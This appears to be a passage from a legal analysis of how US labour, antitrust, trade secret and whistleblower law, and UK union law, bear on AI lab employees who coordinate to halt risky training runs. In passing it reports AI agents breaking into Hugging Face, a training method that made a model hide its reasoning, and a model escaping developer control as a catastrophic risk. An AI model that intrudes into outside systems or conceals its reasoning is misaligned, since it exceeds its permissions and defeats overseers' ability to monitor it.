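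In E.I. du Pont (1993), the Labor Board described dealing with an employer as a pattern in which employees make proposals and managers respond to them. A group that only writes to Congress is therefore probably not a labour organisation, and a single unanswered letter to two chief executives probably doesn't make it one. In 2006 the Board's lawyers concluded that a New York restaurant workers' centre was not a labour organisation, even though it had negotiated with restaurants to settle its members' legal claims.

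The 300 researchers who pledged to refuse training runs without human review would probably qualify as a labour organisation if they elected people to discuss assignments and supervision with the two labs. That status would help them claim the labour exemption from antitrust law, but it would also bring them under section 8(b)(4). They could hardly deny the status before the Board after relying on it in an antitrust case.

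A group that is not a labour organisation may still be sued. The First Circuit explained in 1981 that section 303 displaces state law on peaceful secondary action by unions. A company could argue that state law still applies to other groups, and sue their members personally for interfering with its contracts.

If an existing union helps, the effect depends on what it does. The Communications Workers of America helped dismissed Google engineers file charges, and that kind of help does not turn a protest into a boycott. But if the union called on a cloud company's staff to refuse work for Birch, a labour organisation would clearly be involved. Employees who passed on the call might be its agents, because a person can be an agent under the Act without actual authorisation. The union would also have enough money to be worth suing, although a section 303 judgment could not be collected from its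 members' own savings.

Staff of SpaceX's AI business may fall outside section 8(b)(4) for the same reason that they may fall outside section 7: the Act does not count people who work for a company under the Railway Labor Act as employees. A group made up only of such people would not meet the definition of a labor organization. A group that also included Alder's staff would lose this advantage. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that federal courts could not issue an injunction against a railway union that picketed railways not involved in its dispute.

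### Disputes with one's own employer

The main case on the difference between primary and secondary action is National Woodwork v. NLRB (1967). Frouge, a building contractor, needed 3,600 doors for a housing project in Philadelphia. Carpenters there usually cut and fitted blank doors on site, and their union's contract said that members would not handle doors fitted elsewhere. Frouge ordered ready-fitted doors anyway. When the carpenters refused to hang them, Frouge sent the doors back and bought blank ones. The door manufacturers complained that the union had forced Frouge to stop using their products.

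The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the union by five votes to four, although the statute read literally supported the manufacturers. It reasoned that Congress had wanted to protect neutrals, and Frouge was not neutral in a dispute about its own carpenters' work. The Court asked whether the union was trying to preserve work for Frouge's employees or was using Frouge to achieve something elsewhere. The carpenters refused ready-fitted doors even if other members of their union had made them, which the Court considered good evidence that the aim was to preserve work. The manufacturers' lost sales did not matter, because a primary strike stays primary however badly it hurts other companies.

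The union lost against three other contractors on similar facts. Their customers had specified ready-fitted doors, so the contractors had no power to give the carpenters what they wanted. The Board concluded that the union's real target was the customers, and the Supreme Court approved this kind of reasoning in a 1977 case. Alder decides how large its own models are, so its staff can strike against Alder over their part in training those models. If Alder only rented a model from Birch and had no say in how Birch trained it, a strike against Alder over the training would probably be secondary.

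### The boycott of Soviet cargo

The dockworkers' boycott over the invasion of Afghanistan led to the Jacksonville Bulk Terminals case and to a separate lawsuit under section 8(b)(4). The union's president, Thomas Gleason, ordered the boycott on 9 January 1980 in ports from Maine to Texas, and the union's leaders said the members had demanded it.

Allied International, an American company, imported birch and plywood from the Soviet Union on American ships belonging to Waterman Steamship Lines. Waterman paid a stevedoring firm, John T. Clark & Son, to unload the ships in Boston, and Clark hired its dockworkers through the union. One of the ships, the Walton, was in Boston on the day of the order with wood for several ports. Gleason let the dockworkers finish unloading it in Boston but not at the other ports, so the whole cargo went into storage in Boston. A second ship took on only a third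 of its planned load in Leningrad and delivered it to Montreal, and Waterman refused to carry a third shipment. Allied had to cut its purchases and risked being unable to supply its own customers.

Allied sued the union and its Boston branch for damages. The trial judge dismissed the claim because he saw the boycott as purely political, but the First Circuit reinstated it. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed unanimously with the First Circuit in International Longshoremen's Association v. Allied International (1982). The union had no dispute with Allied, Waterman or Clark, and wanted nothing from them. The Court called the union's goals understandable and even commendable, but held that Congress had passed the ban on secondary boycotts to protect neutral companies from this kind of burden.

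The union argued that it only wanted to free its members from work they found morally repugnant, and that any effect on trade was incidental. The Court answered that a union is responsible for the foreseeable results of its actions. It also refused to make an exception for political boycotts, since the statute contains none and judges would struggle to separate political aims from labour aims. The Court rejected the First Amendment argument because it saw the boycott as coercion rather than communication.

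The case is a serious problem for AI employees who refuse work for the public's sake. An unselfish motive may help them in antitrust law, but under section 8(b)(4), if they ask their own employer for nothing, that is evidence that their real dispute is with someone else. The First Circuit thought it worse for a union to use its power over neutrals for a political aim than for a labour one. It said the dockworkers could have held meetings, handed out leaflets or lobbied Congress instead.

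The boycott lasted until June 1981. In 1987 the First Circuit upheld damages of $8,055,490, including profits lost up to January 1984, plus interest. The Boston branch had closed only one port, but it was liable for the full amount because it had willingly joined the national boycott. A small union that joined an industry-wide action against a lab could likewise be liable for all the damages.

The ruling does not conflict with Jacksonville Bulk Terminals, in which an employer tried to enforce a no-strike clause. At the U.S. Supreme Court hearing in Allied's case, the union's lawyer called Allied "a customer of a customer" of the dockworkers' employer. A company can therefore sue under section 303 even if it has no direct dealings with the people who refuse to work.

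### Four ways to press for the same limit

Suppose a labour organisation wants both Alder and Birch to stop training models above a certain size. It could try any of the following.

| Action | Company under pressure | Company it hopes to change | Lawful under section 8(b)(4)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab's staff strike their own employer | Alder and Birch | The same | Yes |
| Alder's staff strike until Birch also pauses | Alder | Birch | Probably not if the labs do business together; otherwise unclear |
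| A cloud company's staff refuse to serve Birch | The cloud company | Birch | No |
| Alder's staff give leaflets to Birch's customers | Birch's customers | Birch | Yes, if the leaflets only persuade |

Employees at two rival AI companies can plan parallel strikes together, choose the same date and make the same demand. Each strike stays primary as long as the strikers want something their own employer can grant, although the coordination still raises antitrust questions.

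A strike to make Alder drop a particular customer is riskier. In National Woodwork, the Court quoted a Senate report on what Congress meant to ban, and one example was a strike to make an employer stop dealing with another employer. If a union had called a strike to support the Google researchers' April 2026 request about classified military work, someone could have charged the union with trying to end Google's business with the Pentagon. The union's best answer would have been that its members objected to their own assignments.

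If Alder's staff went on strike until Birch paused, they would be using Alder to change Birch's behaviour. In NLRB v. Operating Engineers (1971), a union wanted its members to get the job of running a subcontractor's welding machine, so it pressured the main contractor to impose the union's rules on all the subcontractors. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this pressure was plainly secondary, even though the union would have been satisfied if the subcontractor had changed its policy and kept its contract.

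The main contractor in that case could threaten to end the subcontractor's contract. If Alder and Birch only compete, Alder has no business with Birch to cut off, so the statute's wording does not fit well. But many AI companies do business with their rivals. Google, for example, supplies computing power to Anthropic. Even if the strike is lawful, Alder could probably fire the strikers, because it cannot give them what they want.

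Organisers can start a secondary boycott by accident. If staff at two labs, Alder and Birch, promise to stay on strike until both labs adopt a limit, and Alder adopts it first, Alder's staff will then be striking only because Birch has not. It is safer for each group to promise to return once its own employer agrees, but Alder may then refuse to move first for fear of losing its lead.

**A refusal to serve a lab** is very close to the Soviet cargo case. The cloud company is neutral, and the refusal is meant to deprive Birch of computing power. Birch could sue more easily than Allied could, because it buys directly from the strikers' employer. If a labour organisation had called for the refusal, the staff could not defend themselves by saying that each had acted out of conscience.

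The result could change if the cloud company were not neutral. Under the ally doctrine, a company loses its neutrality if it takes on work that a strike has interrupted, or if it and the struck company are effectively a single employer. If Birch's researchers went on strike and Birch paid the cloud company's engineers to finish the researchers' training run, those engineers could lawfully refuse. The cloud company's staff could also strike over their own working conditions, such as night shifts spent maintaining Birch's machines, even if Birch lost computing power as a result.

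Picket lines are a further exception. A technician from the cloud company may refuse to enter Birch's building during a strike there without breaking section 8(b)(4), but only if the strikers' union approved the strike and Birch is legally required to recognise that union. Most American labs have no such union.

**Leaflets to customers.** In DeBartolo v. Florida Gulf Coast Trades Council (1988), a union believed a contractor was underpaying its workers on a new department store at a Tampa mall. For about three weeks, the union handed out leaflets at the mall's entrances, asking people not to shop at any of the 85 or so stores until the mall's owner promised to use only contractors that paid fair wages. The union also made clear in the leaflets that it was not asking the stores' employees to strike.

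The U.S. Supreme Court found no violation, even though the stores had nothing to do with the builder's wages. Customers persuaded by a leaflet to stay away have not been coerced, and neither has a store that loses their business. The Court also wanted to avoid a reading of the statute that might violate the First Amendment. Alder's staff could therefore ask people to cancel their Birch subscriptions, or ask a bank to stop buying Birch's models. They could not lawfully ask the bank's programmers to refuse to work with those models, because that would be inducing a neutral company's employees to stop work.

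Picketing carries more risk than handing out leaflets because courts treat a picket line as more than persuasion. A union with a dispute at Birch may picket a shop to ask customers not to buy Birch's product there, but it may not picket for a boycott of the whole shop. If a small software company sold almost nothing except a service built on Birch's model, even a picket against that one service would be illegal because it could threaten to ruin the company.

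### Contract clauses against dealing with another lab

Employees might also try to apply the pressure through a contract. Suppose Alder sells computing power to other labs, and a union at Alder asks it to promise not to supply any lab that refuses to pause. Under section 8(e), an employer's promise to a union not to do business with someone else is void, and both sides break the law by making it. A strike to obtain such a promise would also violate section 8(b)(4).

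Congress added section 8(e) in 1959 because the Supreme Court had held the year before that the existing ban on secondary boycotts did not stop an employer from voluntarily promising a union not to do business with another company. The section has exceptions for building sites and the clothing industry, but none for technology companies.

A clause can still be valid if it protects the work of the employer's own staff. According to the NLRB's guide *Hot cargo agreements (Section 8(e))*, the staff must have a fair claim to that work, for example because they already do it or used to. A promise that Alder will not assign its researchers to untested models should be valid, because it concerns only their own duties. A promise that Alder will not train models above a certain size falls outside section 8(e), because it does not restrict Alder's dealings with anyone else.

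The closest match to the carpenters' contract would be a promise by Alder not to buy a model from Birch to do research that Alder's own staff now do. The Court in National Woodwork was openly sympathetic to workers who bargain over automation. But the carpenters won partly because they objected to all ready-fitted doors, whoever made them. If Alder's researchers accepted a research model that Alder had built and refused only Birch's, the clause would look like a boycott of Birch.

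Changing the wording would not make the promise to cut off labs that refuse to pause lawful, because its whole purpose is to change what other companies do. The union could also lose its antitrust exemption by making the promise, as the union in Connell did with a similar clause, and the excluded lab could then sue for treble damages.

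## What employees may tell colleagues at a rival company

Staff at Alder and Birch avoid the ban on secondary boycotts if each group strikes only against its own employer. But a researcher at Alder who promises to stop work if Birch's researchers stop still needs to know whether they have. Birch might give a halted training run to other staff or restart it under a new name, and usually only people inside Birch would know. Companies keep such information secret, so employees who check whether a pledge is being kept may break the law.

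An employee's confidentiality contract, her duty of loyalty to her employer and trade secret law all limit what she may say. They overlap, but a disclosure can breach one without breaching the others.

### Confidentiality contracts and the duty of loyalty

The contract usually covers the most information, commonly everything non-public about the company's business, even if it is not valuable enough to be a trade secret. If Alder sued for breach, it would have to prove a loss to recover much money, and California does not allow punitive damages for breach of contract. Alder is therefore more likely to dismiss a researcher who shares such information than to sue her over the contract alone.

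Courts do not enforce every confidentiality clause. In Brown v. TGS Management (2020), a California appeals court struck down terms so broad that they would have kept a former employee of a trading firm from working in his field again. Employers also cannot use contracts to stop staff from discussing their pay or making reports that whistleblower statutes protect.

Even without a contract, employees owe their company a duty of loyalty, so they may not help a competitor against it while they work there. In Bancroft-Whitney v. Glen (1966), the president of a law book publisher secretly agreed to join a rival. Before he left, he gave the rival a list of colleagues worth hiring, along with their salaries. The California Supreme Court held that he had breached his duty and that the rival was liable too. An officer owes a stricter duty than an engineer does, but an engineer who passes her team's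 plans to a rival runs a similar legal risk. The duty mostly ends when the job does, although former employees must still keep their old employer's secrets.

### How trade secret law applies to a conversation

To win under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, Alder would have to prove that the information was a trade secret and that the defendant misappropriated it. A person misappropriates a secret by acquiring it through improper means, or by disclosing or using it without consent while under a duty to keep it secret or knowing that it came from someone under that duty. Improper means include theft, bribery and persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy. Working the secret out independently is lawful. California's statute uses nearly the same definitions.

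An employee can misappropriate a trade secret by sharing it, even if she learned it honestly in her job. Suppose a researcher at Alder tells a friend at Birch that a new training method made Alder's model hide its reasoning, so Alder dropped it. The fact that a method fails can be a trade secret, because knowing it saves a rival the cost of trying the method. The friend may be liable if he pressed her for the information, or if he uses it or passes it on when he ought to know that she was not free to share it. His safest course is to ask for no more details and talk to a lawyer. If he reports the conversation to Birch's lawyers, he protects himself and Birch but may expose her.

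A court can order the defendants not to use or disclose the secret. It can also award Alder its losses plus any of the defendants' gains not already counted in those losses, or a reasonable royalty instead. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can award up to twice that amount on top, plus legal fees. A proven loss of $2 million could cost the defendants $6 million before fees. Alder has three years to sue from when it discovered the misappropriation or should have discovered it.

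The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes some of the same conduct a crime. According to govinfo's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, an individual faces up to ten years in prison under section 1832 for stealing or passing on a trade secret, or for receiving one they know was stolen. The section also covers attempts and conspiracies, but unlike the Sherman Act, it requires at least one act to carry out the conspiracy.

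Under Section 1832, the prosecutor must prove that the defendant intended the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that the owner would be harmed. A researcher who shares a test result so that both labs will stop could argue that she didn't intend anyone to profit. A prosecutor might answer that Birch profits from learning that Alder's launch will be delayed. Her defence looks fairly good if she only gives a warning, but weak if she hands over code or model designs.

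The risk is much greater if the pledge includes staff of a lab that a foreign government controls. Section 1831 carries up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million for someone who takes or passes on a trade secret knowing it will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. The benefit does not have to be economic. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade secret theft after he copied files about Google's AI computing systems while working with Chinese companies.

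### Sorting information by risk

In the table, "safe" means that a lawsuit over the disclosure would probably fail. In some cases, Alder could still legally dismiss the person who made it.

| What a researcher at Alder tells one at Birch | Risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Her own pay and working conditions | Safe | Employers in California may not forbid such talk |
| An evaluation that Alder has published | Safe | It is no longer secret |
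| Her opinion that AI development is too fast | Safe | It reveals nothing about Alder |
| Whether she has personally stopped work | Usually safe | It concerns her own conduct, but could reveal a project |
| An unreleased test result | Doubtful | It probably breaches her contract and may be a trade secret |
| The schedule of a training run | Dangerous | It may be a trade secret and reveals Alder's future plans |
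| Plans to buy or rent computing power | Dangerous | The same |
| The release date of a model | Dangerous | The same |

Pay is the clearest example of what employees may discuss. California's Labor Code forbids employers to require silence about wages or working conditions, and it covers supervisors, whom section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act does not protect. The protection for talk about working conditions does not extend to trade secrets, but such talk can reveal them. A researcher may tell a friend at a rival company that her team works every night and is exhausted. If she adds that the nights will end on 14 June, when the training run finishes, she also discloses the training schedule, which may be a trade secret.

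An Alder employee can discuss a published evaluation with a colleague at Birch as long as she adds nothing from inside the company. If Alder reports that its model passed a test and she says that it failed the first four attempts, she is disclosing an unreleased result. The same limit applies after a leak. If a newspaper prints a rumour about Alder's next model and she confirms it, Birch learns that the rumour is true, which it could not have learned from the newspaper.

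Opinions can reveal facts in the same way. Saying "we should all slow down" is safe, but saying "you would slow down too if you had seen last week's results" reveals to Birch that something happened last week.

Sharing unreleased test results is legally uncertain, and the risk depends largely on how much detail the employee gives. An Alder researcher who says only that a model failed a safety test has probably breached her contract, but Alder would struggle to show what loss the remark caused. The full results, with the prompts and methods that produced them, could save Birch months of work and are much more likely to be a trade secret. The safest way to share a result is to ask Alder to publish it or send it to Birch officially.

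AI companies already have official channels for sharing information with each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, although Felstead notes that very little is public about how it works. He also describes an exercise that year in which OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. An employee who takes part in such a project has her employer's consent to share what the project covers, but she would lose that defence if she mentioned a release date in casual conversation.

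### Why future plans are also an antitrust problem

Training schedules, plans for computing power and release dates show how much a company will produce and when. A company that knows its rival will release nothing before autumn can safely delay its own model or keep its price high. Rivals can compete less in this way without promising each other anything.

The U.S. Supreme Court first condemned an exchange like this in American Column & Lumber v. United States (1921). Hardwood producers with about a third of national output sent their trade association detailed reports on their sales, stocks and production. The association circulated the reports, held meetings to discuss future output and repeatedly warned members against producing too much. Prices rose sharply. The Court found an illegal conspiracy even though the members had signed no agreement to limit production.

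In Maple Flooring v. United States (1925), the Supreme Court allowed a trade association to circulate average costs and figures on past sales. In the Gypsum case of 1978, the Court said that exchanging information is not illegal per se and that its legality depends largely on the structure of the industry and the kind of information. Sharing current or future plans is riskier than sharing old averages, and exchanges are riskier when a few companies dominate the market. Both factors apply when employees of rival AI companies discuss their next frontier models.

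Felstead makes the same point about official safety projects. Labs may need to give each other access to unreleased models, and he warns that these exchanges could reveal projected release dates or pricing plans and so weaken competition. Even if no one shares a date, a rival's engineers might infer from a model how soon it will be ready. He mentions a 2014 policy statement in which the federal antitrust agencies supported sharing information about cyber threats, reasoning that it is usually technical and unlikely to help companies coordinate on prices. By analogy, warning a rival that a certain training method produces deceptive models should carry less antitrust risk than disclosing the date of a training run.

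Two engineers who exchange plans without authority do not necessarily implicate their companies, but the legal risk grows if the information reaches the people who set the schedules, or if the engineers exchange it to enforce a pledge. Suppose 300 researchers agree to stop work and then send each other weekly reports of cancelled training runs. A plaintiff would argue that the researchers were using the reports to enforce an output restriction, and the researchers would need the labour exemption to cover the reports as well as the stoppage.

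Antitrust law treats discussions of pay differently when they are between employers rather than employees. In Todd v. Exxon (2001), a federal appeals court revived a suit against oil companies that had allegedly compared current and future salaries. Two engineers at Alder and Birch may tell each other what they earn, but the companies' heads of personnel should not compare their budgets for next year's raises.

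People who organise a pledge can avoid most of these problems by relying on facts that nobody has to leak. For example, the pledge could take effect once 150 people at each lab have publicly announced they are taking leave. These announcements would not prove that the training runs had stopped, because Alder and Birch could give the work to others. An outside tester could supply better evidence, but would need both labs' permission and cooperation, and the labs' agreements with the tester could raise antitrust questions.

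A new antitrust exemption would remove only part of employees' legal risk. Felstead describes a draft bill from the Law Reform Institute, the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, that would let people share information about the risks of advanced models in order to prevent or reduce them. As he quotes it, the exemption covers only the antitrust laws. A researcher who gave Birch a secret test result under that bill could still face a claim from Alder for breach of contract or misappropriation.

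### Reporting to the government or a lawyer

The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives employees a limited right to disclose trade secrets. Under section 1833(b) of title 18, a person is not liable under any federal or state trade secret law for telling a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The same immunity covers secrets disclosed in court filings made under seal. *Navigating whistleblower immunity for trade secret misappropriation*, by Wallerstein and Stabile, reports that a court has applied this immunity to a claim under state trade secret law.

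The immunity does not cover telling a friend at Birch, however dangerous the model, because he is neither an official nor the researcher's lawyer. It also does not cover telling journalists, outside safety researchers or foreign governments. A researcher who first reports a secret properly and then repeats it to Birch has immunity only for the report.

The requirement of a suspected violation is also a serious limit, because a model can be dangerous without breaking any law. If a researcher gives a senator a secret test result to show that Congress should regulate AI, she is arguing for a new law rather than reporting a breach of an existing one. She can make her argument without the secret, or first ask a lawyer whether the result suggests a violation she had not thought of, such as a false statement to investors or a breach of the state laws on frontier AI.

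The immunity does not always end a case early. In Unum v. Loftus (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken boxes of documents and given them to his lawyer. He argued that he was immune because he was reporting wrongdoing. The federal judge refused to dismiss the case because there was not yet enough evidence of what he had taken and why. An employee is safer if she gives her lawyer only the documents that show the suspected violation.

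According to PolicyRisk's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the section does not excuse accessing files without permission. It also requires any contract between an employer and employee about confidential information to mention the immunity or refer to a company policy on reporting violations. An employer that omits this notice cannot collect extra damages or legal fees from that employee. The rule also protects contractors and consultants. An employee who is unsure of her position should therefore check whether her contract contains the notice.

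### Whistleblower statutes

Section 1833(b) gives immunity from liability for disclosing trade secrets, but it does not protect anyone from dismissal. An AI employee needs a whistleblower statute for that protection, and each statute covers only certain people who make certain reports to certain recipients.

| Law | Who is protected | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate |
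| Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code | Any employee | A violation of federal, state or local law | A government body, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate |
| Section 740 of New York's Labor Law | Current and former employees, and some contractors | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | A violation of federal law involving AI, a security vulnerability, or a failure to respond to a serious danger | Federal agencies, Congress, or a manager |

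SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Such a risk could arise, for example, if a model helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. The employee needs reasonable cause for her belief but does not have to be right. A developer may not use a confidentiality contract to stop her from making a report the law covers. If it dismisses her and she shows that her report contributed to the decision, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

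Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally and update them monthly on what the company has done. But SB 53 does not cover many of the people who signed the 2026 letters. An engineer who only makes models faster is probably not responsible for assessing safety risks, so she would have to rely on section 1102.5 and point to a violation of law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. An early version included whistleblower protection, but the enacted version does not appear to, so employees in New York have to rely on section 740. That section may suit AI researchers well because it protects any employee who reasonably believes there is a specific danger to the public, even if no law has been broken. Before going to a public body, an employee must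 usually try to tell her employer, unless she has good reason to fear the consequences. The RAISE Act should make violations easier to identify, since a developer that hides a serious incident will be breaking the law.

Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties, and members of the House introduced a matching bill. The bills would let employees complain to the Labor Department, then sue in federal court if it did not decide within 180 days. Employees could win reinstatement and double back pay, and a company could not make them give up these rights by contract. Neither bill appears to have become law.

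None of these laws protects a disclosure to a colleague at a rival. SB 53 does let an employee tell a colleague who can investigate, but only one at her own company. A researcher who wants Birch to know about a danger at Alder could report it to the California attorney general and ask the office to warn the other labs. The attorney general does not have to warn them, and the warning might come too late.

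### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026, which shows how risky outside contacts can be even for people whose jobs require them. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a program manager on the safety team, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

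OpenAI said the three researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It also denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns.

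Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says that OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) says that OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company.

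Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own version of events in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak says that OpenAI told him, only orally, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. They reply that close contact with METR was essential to the investigation, that OpenAI was still writing its policies during the work, and that he tried to follow those policies as they stood. OpenAI had authorised contact with METR, so the dispute seems to be about what he said or how he said it.

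Wang says the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it, but they did not. It says she then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. The letter also denies that any of the three leaked information about a new OpenAI model design to The Information, a news site.

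Balesni's case is the closest to coordination across rival firms. He was working on commitments between companies to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can still check what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. The letter says that this work needed extensive contact with outsiders, that board members and senior executives knew about it, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He still lost his job, even though, if the letter is right, he had taken most of the precautions a lawyer would recommend.

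His situation also shows a conflict between secrecy law and antitrust law. Executives' approval is a good defence against a claim that he disclosed secrets without consent, but it also makes it easier to treat any resulting agreement as OpenAI's own. If the labs agreed not to build models that cannot be monitored, a plaintiff could call that an output restriction, though the labs could answer that it was a safety standard.

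The researchers might struggle to win a case under the whistleblower laws. SB 53 probably covers the jobs of at least Korbak and Balesni, and it would protect concerns they raised with their managers, but it does not list outside evaluators or safety researchers among the people they may report to. Their case would be strongest if they could show that OpenAI punished them for internal warnings and used the outside contacts as an excuse. Section 7 seems less promising, because their work with METR and other companies was about model safety rather than their own working conditions.

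No lawsuit or labour charge by the three researchers appears to have become public. They have until about the end of March 2027 to file a charge with the Labor Board. Constantin reports that on 29 October, 20 House Democrats sent OpenAI a letter with 11 sets of questions to answer by 13 November. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss people for sharing safety information, though the letter cannot get anyone reinstated.

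The lawmakers also wrote that, months before the Hugging Face incident, two other OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. SB 53 protects that kind of internal warning if the employee has a safety role and reasonably believes the danger is serious enough.

Disappearing messages carry their own legal risk. People who expect a lawsuit must keep evidence that bears on it, and in 2023 a federal judge in San Francisco sanctioned Google for letting employees' chats auto-delete during an antitrust case. Employees of the four companies being sued in the Buist case should therefore ask a lawyer before deleting messages about slowing down. Messages on employees' own phones may not stay private either. California restricts employers' access to personal accounts, but it lets them ask for relevant messages when investigating misconduct.

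### Earlier disputes over what OpenAI's staff could say

OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 in a similar dispute. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, summarises his account. He says he wrote a memo warning that the company needed to protect its models and algorithms better against spies, and that he received an official warning for sharing it with the board after a major security incident. He says the company later accused him of leaking because he had sent outside researchers a document on safety planning, from which he believed he had removed everything sensitive. An employee and her employer can disagree about what is sensitive, and under at-will employment the employer can usually act on its own view.

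OpenAI also tried to control what people said after they left. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose their vested shares. The agreement forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over safety concerns, refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI's chief executive apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company then released most former employees from the promise.

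The promise not to criticise went further than a duty of secrecy, because it also covered opinions and facts already public. Releasing people from it did not free them to disclose confidential information. Platformer remarked that the signatories of the June 2024 open letter accused OpenAI of recklessness but offered few details. Their confidentiality agreements may explain why. Anyone leaving an AI company has good reason to read the exit agreement with a lawyer before signing it, and to check whether she would be giving up rights in return for something she already owns.

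### Lawsuits over secrets

AI companies and their investors consider secrets a large part of a lab's value, and several companies have sued over them. In 2025, xAI sued an engineer who had planned to join OpenAI, alleging that he had copied confidential files before leaving. A federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. The same year, Scale AI, which supplies training data, sued its competitor Mercor and a former employee, alleging that he had taken more than 100 confidential documents.

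A trade secret dispute can lead to criminal charges as well as a lawsuit. Anthony Levandowski left Google's self-driving car project in 2016 after downloading thousands of files, and Uber soon bought his new company. Waymo, Google's sister company, sued Uber and settled in 2018 for Uber shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him before he served the sentence.

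Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that federal prosecutors recently charged a former OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder behind a television in a room that executives used.

All these cases involve files or recordings, and most involve someone who allegedly hoped to gain from them. No AI company appears to have sued an employee for telling a rival's staff about a safety problem out of concern for the public. Suing would bring the company bad publicity and force it to discuss the safety problem in court. But the statutes contain no general exception for good motives, and a company that wanted to stop a pledge could use a leaked schedule as a reason to sue its organisers.

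### Leaving for a rival

Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that stop people from working in a lawful profession. In Edwards v. Arthur Andersen (2008), the state's Supreme Court refused to make an exception for narrow or reasonable restrictions. Since 2024, California law has also barred employers from trying to enforce such a contract against someone who signed it in another state. A researcher may therefore leave Alder over its safety record and start at Birch the next day, alone or with colleagues.

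The rule protects employees only after they leave. Alder may forbid its current employees to work for a competitor, and a senior manager who recruits her own team for Birch before resigning risks the same result as the publisher's president. Other states offer less protection. New York courts, for example, enforce non-compete clauses that they consider reasonable. The Federal Trade Commission gave up its attempt at a national ban in September 2025.

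In Whyte v. Schlage Lock (2002), a California appeals court rejected the argument that a former employee could not do a similar job for a rival without using what she knows. The Defend Trade Secrets Act also forbids courts from stopping someone taking a job merely because of the information she has. Alder would need evidence that its former employee was threatening to misuse its secrets, such as a copied folder or a message promising Birch the details.

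A researcher who moves to Birch may bring her general skills, including the judgment she developed by working on Alder's models. She may tell her colleagues that she left because she thought Alder was moving too fast. She may not bring Alder's documents or reveal which safety test failed, when the next training run starts or how many chips Alder has ordered. Before leaving, she should return her devices and ask Alder how to deal with any company files in her personal accounts, because deleting them herself could look like destroying evidence.

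## How the answers differ in the United Kingdom and the European Union

The first recognised union at a frontier AI lab may be in London, where employees need a union and a ballot far more than in California. British law protects a properly organised strike better than US law does, but it allows strikes for fewer purposes.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Days later, staff at Google DeepMind in London asked the company to recognise the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. The CWU said that 98 per cent had voted for the request, but *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that only CWU members at DeepMind had voted. The often-quoted figure of 1,000 workers is the number the unions would represent,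 not the number who have joined.

The staff want Google to stop supplying AI to the US and Israeli militaries and to restore its promise, dropped in 2025, not to build weapons or certain surveillance tools. They also want an independent ethics body and the right for individual employees to refuse projects on moral grounds. A DeepMind employee writing in ZNetwork's *AI Workers Against the War Machine* adds the more conventional aim of winning assurances about redundancies caused by automation.

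DeepMind staff in several countries have considered "research strikes". Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* describes these as abstaining from work expected to significantly improve core products such as Gemini. One worker told The National (2026) only that staff "would discuss" the idea. No research strike appears to have taken place.

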